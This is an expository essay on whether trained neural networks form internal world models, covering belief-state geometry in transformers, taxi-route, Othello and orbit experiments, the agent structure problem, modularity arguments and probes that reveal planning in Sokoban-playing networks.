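Shai and colleagues tested the theory on data for which they could calculate the right answer. The data came from a process that moves at random between three hidden states and emits one of three symbols at each step. An observer's belief state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each new symbol moves the point, and the points it can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Predicting the symbols as well as possible requires infinitely many belief states, even though the process that generates them has only three hidden states.

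They trained a transformer to predict the next symbol, then used linear regression to look for the belief states in the 64 activations of its final layer. They found a plane in which the activations formed the predicted fractal. Two checks showed that the fractal wasn't an artifact of the regression. A regression fitted on 20% of the data still put the other 80% in roughly the right places. When they shuffled which belief went with which sequence, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle.

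For this process, though, the fractal is weaker evidence than it looks, because the network has to compute the probabilities of the next symbol anyway, and those probabilities largely determine the belief. In a second process, different beliefs can give the same next-symbol probabilities. This process emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1, and repeats. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, so a network that represented only the next-symbol probabilities could ignore the first bit at that point, even though it helps determine the third. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between the correct beliefs closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and matched distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The beliefs were spread across several layers and couldn't be recovered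 from the last one, where the network needs only its next prediction.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five independent processes and merged their outputs into a single stream with 432 possible symbols, so nothing in the data marked the five parts. A joint belief about all five would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 10. The trained network's activations varied in about ten dimensions, and networks with room for all 242 gave similar results. In this case, the compact predictor's layout matched the world's. When the researchers made the parts slightly dependent, so that separate beliefs would lose information, the networks still learned separate beliefs first. A layout that matches the world's apparent parts may therefore result partly from the network's own bias, as well as from the data.

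These worlds are tiny, and the same thing is harder to show for ordinary text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched a network's activations for triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts. A set of features can form such a shape without encoding beliefs if each feature responds to a different range of the same variable. Only one candidate passed both a prediction test and an intervention test, and the paper presents its findings as preliminary.

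### Good directions from a bad map

The strongest evidence against inferring a model from good prediction comes from a 2024 paper by Vafa and colleagues. They turned Manhattan taxi journeys into lists of directions across a map with 4,580 junctions. Each list started with an origin and a destination. They trained one transformer on shortest routes and another on random walks to predict the next turn. On new pairs of junctions, 97% of the first transformer's routes were the shortest possible.

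The tests used by Vafa and colleagues resemble the definition of causal states, but they consider whether a continuation is possible instead of how probable it is. The compression test measures whether a network allows the same continuations for two routes that have reached the same junction and have the same destination. The distinction test measures whether it finds the differences between the continuations of routes in different states, which should diverge at some point.

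| | Shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted turn is legal | 100% | 100% |
| Linear probe finds the current junction | 91% | 99% |
| Compression (precision) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Distinction (recall) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Routes still valid with detours on 10% of turns | 8% | 100% |

A probe could find the current junction in the first network's activations, but the network usually failed to treat two ways of reaching the same junction alike, so its continuations must also have depended on how it got there. When Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, they needed streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. A true map with random errors at the same rate looked much more like Manhattan.

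These results don't contradict the theory. Vafa and colleagues prove that a predictor that allows exactly the legal turns after every route must have recovered the map. Their networks were only nearly exact, so they could still have a bad map. Small error rates can also lower the compression score a lot. The test samples 30 complete continuations for each pair of routes and fails the pair if any turn in them is acceptable after one route but not the other. If each continuation had 40 turns, a network with one such mismatch per thousand turns would pass only about 30% of the time.

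The detour results are harder to explain away. When detours affected just 1% of turns, only 69% of the first network's routes remained valid. Its training routes averaged about 38 turns, so roughly a third of routes would meet a detour at that rate. This suggests that one detour was usually enough to make a route invalid.

But this network was trained only on shortest routes, so its data contained no examples of what to do after a wrong turn. The random-walk network was trained on many strange routes and handled detours well. Othello shows the same pattern. In the 2024 tests, the network trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and played almost perfectly after forced changes to its moves. Championship games, like shortest routes, cover only a small part of what is possible. A network trained on them scored 0.00, and when 10% of its moves were forced to change, only about 5% of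 its games were valid.

*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) discusses a proposed remedy, which is to train networks to predict several tokens at once. This would penalise them more directly for merging states that lead to different tokens only later on.

### Kepler without Newton

In 2025, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that could predict orbits had also learned the law of gravity. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predicted positions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The search found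 a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including one in which the force varies with the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

The test may have been partly unfair. A light planet follows almost the same path whatever its mass, just as a hammer and a feather fall together on the moon. A record of positions therefore contains very little information about the planet's mass, even though the force depends on it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the data do include information about distances, and three of the five formulas leave distance out.

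In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced some of the failure to the format of the data. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it had to learn which symbols stood for neighbouring places, and learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues trained networks on plain numbers, adding some noise to the inputs so the networks would learn to tolerate their own errors. They then varied how many past positions a network received.

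In the network given two positions, linear probes recovered the gravitational force almost perfectly (R² about 0.999), but the shape of the orbit less well (about 0.9). In the network given 100 positions, they recovered the shape of the ellipse at about 0.998 and the force at about 0.9. The first network seemed to work from the local force, as Newton did, and the second from the shape of the orbit, like Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses without explaining them. Because these results come from probes, they don't establish that either network uses these quantities.

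The Keplerian network was the better predictor. For a single planet circling a fixed sun, the ellipse and the planet's place on it determine all its future motion, so they are an adequate state representation. Liu and colleagues argue that a genuine world model also needs the mechanism, here the law of gravity, and speculate that only the mechanism would carry over to situations unlike the training data. If a second star passed by, for example, the planet would leave its ellipse but still follow the law of gravity. The training data include no such event, so predicting them well gives no reason to expect that a network has learned the law.

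### What an agent needs and a predictor doesn't

A predictor only needs to represent what its data show. If nobody ever stops the conveyor belt, even a perfect predictor of hats and gloves needs no information about what would happen if someone did. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) distinguishes passive predictive models, which learn regularities from observations, from models that predict how an environment responds to actions. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) extends the theory of causal states to systems with inputs, which could be an agent's actions. Finding those states still requires data on the effects of the actions, which the driver's log doesn't contain.

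A predictor also never has to choose what to do. An agent can ignore anything that doesn't affect its decisions, as the commuter could forget the presenter's jokes, but a network that learns to predict the broadcast loses accuracy whenever it fails to predict one. Prediction can therefore require a detailed model of things that no agent would need, while leaving out the goals and trade-offs that determine what to do. Even with a perfect forecast, whether the commuter should take her umbrella also depends on how much else she has to carry.

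## Why training would find a model rather than another solution

The theorems in the earlier sections don't show that training produces the agents they describe, and most of them don't show that those agents keep the information in a part they consult. A delivery robot's regret might never fall far enough for a theorem to apply, and if it did, the robot might still have only a table of which turns to take.

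Several arguments try to bridge these gaps. Most of them are informal, and it helps to begin with what they would have to establish.

### Whether acting like an agent requires being built like one

Scott Garrabrant asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. *Agent structure problem*, a short history of the question, calls the positive answer a "pre-formal conjecture", because nobody has yet defined its terms well enough to prove or refute it.

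Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, described a version of the problem for which another researcher, Thomas Kwa, had offered a $5,000 prize. The hope is to show that a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states very probably contains a world model and a search process, with a probability that approaches 1 as systems get larger or better at steering. The search process takes in any of a wide range of goals and returns a plan, whether or not it tries out actions one by one. The world model takes in observations and answers the search process's queries. Each part may exchange information with the rest of the system only through these inputs and outputs, which makes this a demanding kind of explicit model. Wentworth does not accept proofs that a system merely behaves as if it had these parts, which rules out the coherence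 theorems and the good regulator theorem.

The standard counterexample is a giant lookup table, which contains neither part but can copy any policy that runs for a limited time. Even if something with a model had to fill in the table, the table itself doesn't contain that model.

*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) proposes to exclude such tables by limiting the length of a policy's description. For the town with 100 junctions and 200 roads, the table of two million turns takes about 500 kilobytes, at two bits per turn. A map that lists the roads takes less than one kilobyte, and a program to search it is short. A limit of 10 kilobytes would therefore exclude the table and allow the map. Altair also suggests testing policies in more environments, because a finite table will eventually lack an entry for some case.

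Altair would like a formula that gives the least amount of agent structure a network must have, based on its number of parameters, how long it ran and how well it did. He expects that amount to rise with longer runs, higher performance and shorter descriptions. The limit on description length must still leave room for a policy with agent structure, or it might exclude every policy that performs well. But he hasn't defined "amount of agent structure", and he allows that some policies might perform perfectly with none. Ruling out the full table also doesn't rule out solutions between a table and a map. A 10-kilobyte policy could consist of a few hundred rules of thumb, such as "for addresses north of the river, head for the bridge", and might work nearly as well as a map.

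A comment by Alex Flint under Wentworth's post raises a different difficulty. Suppose an agent first forms a model and then plans with it, improving each gradually. Flint describes another agent that reaches the same plan. It starts with any plan, samples a few possible models of the world, and scores each model by how well it fits the observations. It then adjusts the plan slightly toward what would work better under each model, giving more weight to models with better scores, and repeats the process with new samples. If the tunnel is blocked in most of the high-scoring models, the plan gradually shifts to the bridge. Each sampled model exists only briefly, and the agent never stores one that represents its overall beliefs.

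Performance alone can't favour the tidy agent over Flint's, because both end up with the same plan. But Flint's agent needs more computation, and he says it would be interesting to show that the most efficient version has to separate modelling from planning. In another of his examples, a computer improves a fleet of simple robots by copying whichever did best the day before. The fleet can improve this way without an explicit model, but to speed up the process, its engineers train a model to predict how well any given robot design would perform, then search for designs with good predictions.

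### Choices left until run time

One of Wentworth's reasons to expect agents with internal search comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Finding a good strategy takes a certain number of bits, where each bit halves the set of possible strategies until only good ones remain. Training can do some of the halving, and the trained agent can do the rest as it runs. The agent can base its choices on what it has observed, while a choice fixed in training has to work in every environment the agent may meet.

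Suppose the town has ten gates, each open on half of all mornings, independently of the others, and a board at the depot shows which are open. A fixed route through three gates works one morning in eight. To do better, the robot has to use the board. The board has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns, so the robot could store up to 1,024 routes, or one procedure that reads the board and works out a route. Stored routes would also take a long time to learn, because in 500 mornings the robot would meet only about 39% of the patterns. On most mornings after that, it would have no stored route to use.

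This is a good reason to expect that training will favour agents that compute something at run time. The weakest step in the argument is from computing something to consulting a model. Suppose the robot carries ten parcels, each either fragile or sturdy. There are again 1,024 patterns, and each calls for different handling, but the robot can deal with them all without a model by slowing down whenever it picks up a parcel marked "fragile". That rule works because each parcel can be handled without regard to the others. The gates can't be treated separately in this way, because gate 3 may be worth driving to only if gate 7 behind it is also open.

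Even when the facts interact, a simple rule may be enough. Altair's example is a maze without loops, where an agent that keeps to the left-hand wall always reaches the end. It chooses every turn at run time without a model of the maze. But it may explore many dead ends, so a selection process that rewards speed would favour an agent that could plan a direct route. The argument from deferred choice is therefore strongest where facts interact, the agent can observe them before it has to act, and selection rewards more than eventually reaching the goal.

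Wentworth thinks the "gooder regulator" theorem captures part of this argument, because it also involves an agent that defers a decision until it has more data. But the theorem assumes a limit on what the agent can store, and its proof does not involve selection. He describes a full formal version of the argument as a promising direction for research.

### Broad peaks

Wentworth also expects the most useful selection theorems to concern broad and robust optima, not just the best possible agents. An optimum is broad if small changes to the system's parameters, such as its genes or network weights, do little harm. Evolution and gradient descent move in small steps, so they are unlikely to find an excellent design surrounded by bad ones. An optimum is robust if small, lasting changes to the environment do little harm. Selection works from a limited sample of situations, so designs that suit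 only that sample tend not to last.

He expects broad optima to be modular, meaning that their parts pass little information to one another. He gives three arguments for this, which he calls "hand-wavy". If he is right, a separate world model would at least be the kind of thing that training tends to find.

One argument that training would favor modular networks is that if a part has many parameters but passes only a few numbers to the rest of the system, many changes inside it will leave those numbers the same. However, any network with more parameters than it needs can be changed in ways that don't affect its output, so the argument would have to show that modular networks can be changed in more of these ways.

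Another argument is that most mutations in a modular system damage only one part, so the rest still works. Wentworth himself calls this argument questionable, because it requires a system that can survive the loss of a part. It would apply poorly to a world model that the agent used for every choice, since damage to the model would affect everything the agent did.

The third argument is mathematical. Let f be performance, and let θ₁ and θ₂ be two parameters. At a peak, the second derivatives f₁₁ and f₂₂ measure how sharply performance falls off as each parameter changes alone, and f₁₂ measures how much the effect of changing one depends on the other. The determinant of the matrix of second derivatives is

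f₁₁f₂₂ − f₁₂².

Wentworth points out that this shrinks as the interaction f₁₂ grows, and concludes that peaks are broadest when the interaction is small. He adds that the result extends to many parameters grouped into modules.

The conclusion seems to be backwards. Near a peak, the area of parameter settings that perform within a given margin of the best is proportional to 1 divided by the square root of the determinant. A smaller determinant therefore means a *broader* peak, so with f₁₁ and f₂₂ held fixed, interaction makes the peak broader. For example, suppose that errors of θ₁ and θ₂ in a drone's two motor settings cost it

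θ₁² + θ₂² + 2cθ₁θ₂.

With no interaction (c = 0), the acceptable settings form a circle. With c = 0.8, they form a long ellipse with 1.67 times the area, because an error in one setting can make up for an error in the other. For example, errors of +1 and −1 give a total loss of 2 without the interaction and 0.4 with it.

Wentworth's conclusion holds for the worst direction of change. Errors of +1 in both settings lower performance by 2 without the interaction and by 3.6 with it. But small, independent random changes lower performance by the same amount on average with or without the interaction. So the determinant doesn't show that broad peaks are modular, and by the most natural reading it favours systems whose parts compensate for one another.

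### Goals that change in parts

Wentworth's evidence from biology is stronger. Organisms are modular at many scales. Biologists can fuse part of one protein to another, and the part often keeps its function. They can also turn a fly's antennae into legs by altering particular genes. He also cites simulations in which modular systems evolved when the goals varied in a modular way.

In a 2005 simulation, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved logic circuits with four inputs. At first, a circuit had to output 1 if the first two inputs differed *and* the last two differed. Then the goal changed to the first two differing *or* the last two differing, and it kept alternating. Circuits that evolved this way had a separate part for each comparison and another part that combined the results. Circuits that evolved under a fixed goal usually lacked such separate parts.

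Wentworth reads such results as showing that modularity comes from robustness to variation in the environment. Charlie Steiner suggested in a comment that, for animal body plans, selection may favour modularity because it lets bodies change quickly, rather than because it helps them tolerate change. He thinks modules are useful because they let a small mutation make a big change that isn't automatically harmful, such as adding a whole body segment.

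Kashtan and Alon's circuits fit Steiner's account better. The two goals require opposite outputs for 8 of the 16 possible inputs, so no circuit could be robust to the switch. But a circuit with separate parts could adapt by changing only the part that combined the other parts' results.

By the same reasoning, training might produce a separate world model. Suppose an engineer retrains a delivery robot for a new address every week. The streets stay the same and the destination changes, so a robot that stored the two separately would need to change little each time. But engineers commonly train a network on all the tasks together and give it the goal as an input, so one set of weights has to serve every goal. Adapting quickly then brings no advantage, and if Steiner is right about why modules evolve, this source of modularity is missing. Wentworth's argument also assumes that the environment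 is itself modular, and he notes that there is no general theorem for the effect.

### Not knowing what earns the reward

Thane Ruthenis's *Convergence Towards World-Models* gives a more direct argument. It represents the environment as a network of variables that affect one another over time. An agent can observe some of them and set others, and its reward depends on variables that may be several steps away from both. At first, the agent has no information about which variables those are.

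The agent's task gets harder as the number of steps between its action and the reward variable grows. If the action affects the reward variable directly, the best action depends only on the other things that affect that variable. If the effect passes through other variables first, each of them adds further influences. For example, if three variables directly affect each variable in the network, the best action can depend on two other values at a distance of one step and on as many as 242 at a distance of five. Ruthenis notes that many of these influences may cancel out, so that a simplified model is enough.

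An agent with no model can only use rules such as "if the sensor reads this, do that". A model of the surrounding variables allows rules about things the agent can't sense or that haven't happened yet. Ruthenis also argues that feedback on even the simplest rules carries some information about what causes what, and concludes that a system under selection will tend to discover as many correlations in its environment as it can, because any of them might affect its reward.

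That conclusion would follow for a learner that thought ahead, such as a curious robot that might map the whole town in case the map was useful later. But gradient descent strengthens a connection only if a small increase would improve the score now, so it doesn't reinforce half a map that doesn't yet improve any delivery. Ruthenis also assumes that training can somehow assign credit for a reward to the right actions, which becomes harder as rewards get more distant. The argument is more convincing for networks trained to predict, since they gain from any correlation that improves their predictions.

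Ruthenis identifies another reason why training might stop early. Suppose a robot's reward depends on whether its customers are satisfied, and it soon learns a rule to arrive before nine o'clock. If punctuality accounts for most of the reward, a later rule based on what customers actually want would add very little and might never replace the first, leaving the robot with a model of traffic but not of its customers.

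Ruthenis's case for an explicit model, near the end of the post, starts with how rules choose actions. A rule can always give the same action, look one up in a table, or search the agent's model for actions that lead to some result. If many rules need a search, sharing one search procedure takes less memory than having a separate one for each. But Ruthenis also allows for searches that cover only one part of the model, such as chess, and nothing in the argument guarantees that training will merge them.

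### Separate information in a single part

Nayebi proves that an agent with low regret can't merge histories that require opposite bets, and derives three corollaries about the agent's internal organisation. The first applies the theorem to tests that fall into separate groups. Suppose 90% of a robot's bets are about traffic and 10% are about the weather, its average regret is 1%, and the relevant bets have a margin of at least 0.4. For a random pair of histories and a random traffic bet, the chance that the robot's memory merges the histories even though the bet requires opposite answers is at most 2.5%. For weather bets the limit is 22.5%, because mistakes about a rarely tested subject add less to average regret.

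Nayebi calls this "informational modularity", but the corollary only limits which distinctions the agent can lose, so the agent doesn't have to store them in separate modules. Suppose the robot needs to remember whether the roads are busy and whether it is raining. It could store a single number, with 1 for busy and wet, 2 for quiet and dry, 3 for busy and dry, and 4 for quiet and wet. It would never confuse two situations that matter, yet no part of its memory would be about the weather alone.

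In the second corollary, the same question has opposite answers under different conditions. The camera may show the same ramp in January and July, but betting that the robot will get up it is a bad bet in January and a good one in July. An agent with low enough regret on such bets has to keep track of the season. Nayebi compares such variables, which last a long time and affect many decisions, with the states that neuroscientists associate with emotion, but only in terms of their function.

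The third corollary applies to two agents whose regret on the same tests approaches zero. If neither stores any distinction beyond those that confident bets require, and the tests cover all of those distinctions, their memories can be translated exactly into each other. Nayebi suggests that this may help explain why researchers find similar representations in different networks, and in networks and brains. But the two memories can be laid out very differently. A second robot might have one light for traffic and another for rain, and its memory would still be equivalent to the first robot's single number from 1 to 4. The corollary also assumes that both agents store as little as possible, so something about training would have to make them do so.

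*When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* includes a preference of this general sort in its theorem. It proves that, under mild assumptions, networks recover the hidden variables that generated their data if they learn many tasks and have a "low-degree bias", which is a bias towards functions in which only a few variables interact at a time. This is closer to a theorem about training, because it specifies which of the many adequate solutions a network will tend towards. The recovery is sensitive to the network's architecture, which shows how much the result depends on that bias.

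### Plans inside a Sokoban player

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull, so pushing a box into the wrong corner can make the puzzle impossible. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a network to play Sokoban without giving it an explicit model or a planning procedure. It played very well and solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before moving. This behaviour looked like planning, though a large collection of learned rules might also have produced it.

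In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a network of the same design. The network's activations form a grid that matches the 8 × 8 board, and it updates them three times before each move. The researchers trained linear probes to predict, from the activations at each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto that square, if ever, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes trained on the board itself.

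The probes' readings across the whole board formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the network first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the player wait five moves, the readings predicted its later actions better.

To test whether the network used these routes, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short solution and a long one. They changed the activations so that the probes would output "never" along the short route and a step towards the long route where that route began. The table shows the share of levels, out of 200 of each kind, that the player then solved by the long route. For comparison, they also made changes of similar size based on untrained probes.

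| Layer altered | Player's route: trained probe | Player's route: untrained probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for untrained probes varied widely from probe to probe, and the advantage for box routes is modest in the first layer, but the other differences are large. Bush and colleagues also examined versions of the network saved during training and found that the plans became readable at about the stage when the network began to benefit from extra time.

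A plan represents what will happen on only one course of action, so it is not yet a dynamics model. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found part of such a model in a similar Sokoban network. Certain activations store the direction in which the player will push a box from each square. The weights that connect neighbouring squares encode how each action changes a position, which Taufeeque and colleagues describe as part of a learned transition model. These weights extend a route forwards from a box and backwards from a target. If the route runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so a different route can form.

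This is good evidence that training can produce part of an explicit dynamics model without anyone specifying one. It is less clear that the network has the architecture Wentworth wants to prove. The same weights encode where a push leads and extend the plan, so the model and the search seem to be the same mechanism, somewhat as in Flint's tangled agent.

The network's design probably helped. It applies the same weights at every square, so it has to learn only once that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right, instead of learning this separately for each of the 64 squares. It also has a grid where it can represent routes and several updates to improve them. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a more ordinary image-processing network that played Sokoban, and in a similar network that played a simple version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a generic agent would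 learn to plan in a generic environment.

Sokoban is also close to ideal for the argument from deferred choice, because every level is different, the player can see the whole board before the first move, and the usefulness of one push depends on many others. In other settings, training has produced less orderly solutions. The taxi network's trouble with detours and the many separate rules in an Othello network suggest that a trained network can contain a usable state representation and still depend on rules of thumb for much of what it does.

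Language models that reason in writing are harder to classify. Bush and colleagues compare their player's changes of plan with the way DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained mainly by reinforcement learning, corrects itself partway through an answer. They note that most research on how reasoning emerges in networks has provided behavioural evidence, and a written correction is also behavioural evidence. But a model that writes out a map of a maze and rereads it before each move has a separate record to consult, even if its activations contain no map. A researcher could test whether the record affects the model's moves by changing one wall in the text and seeing whether the next move changes too.
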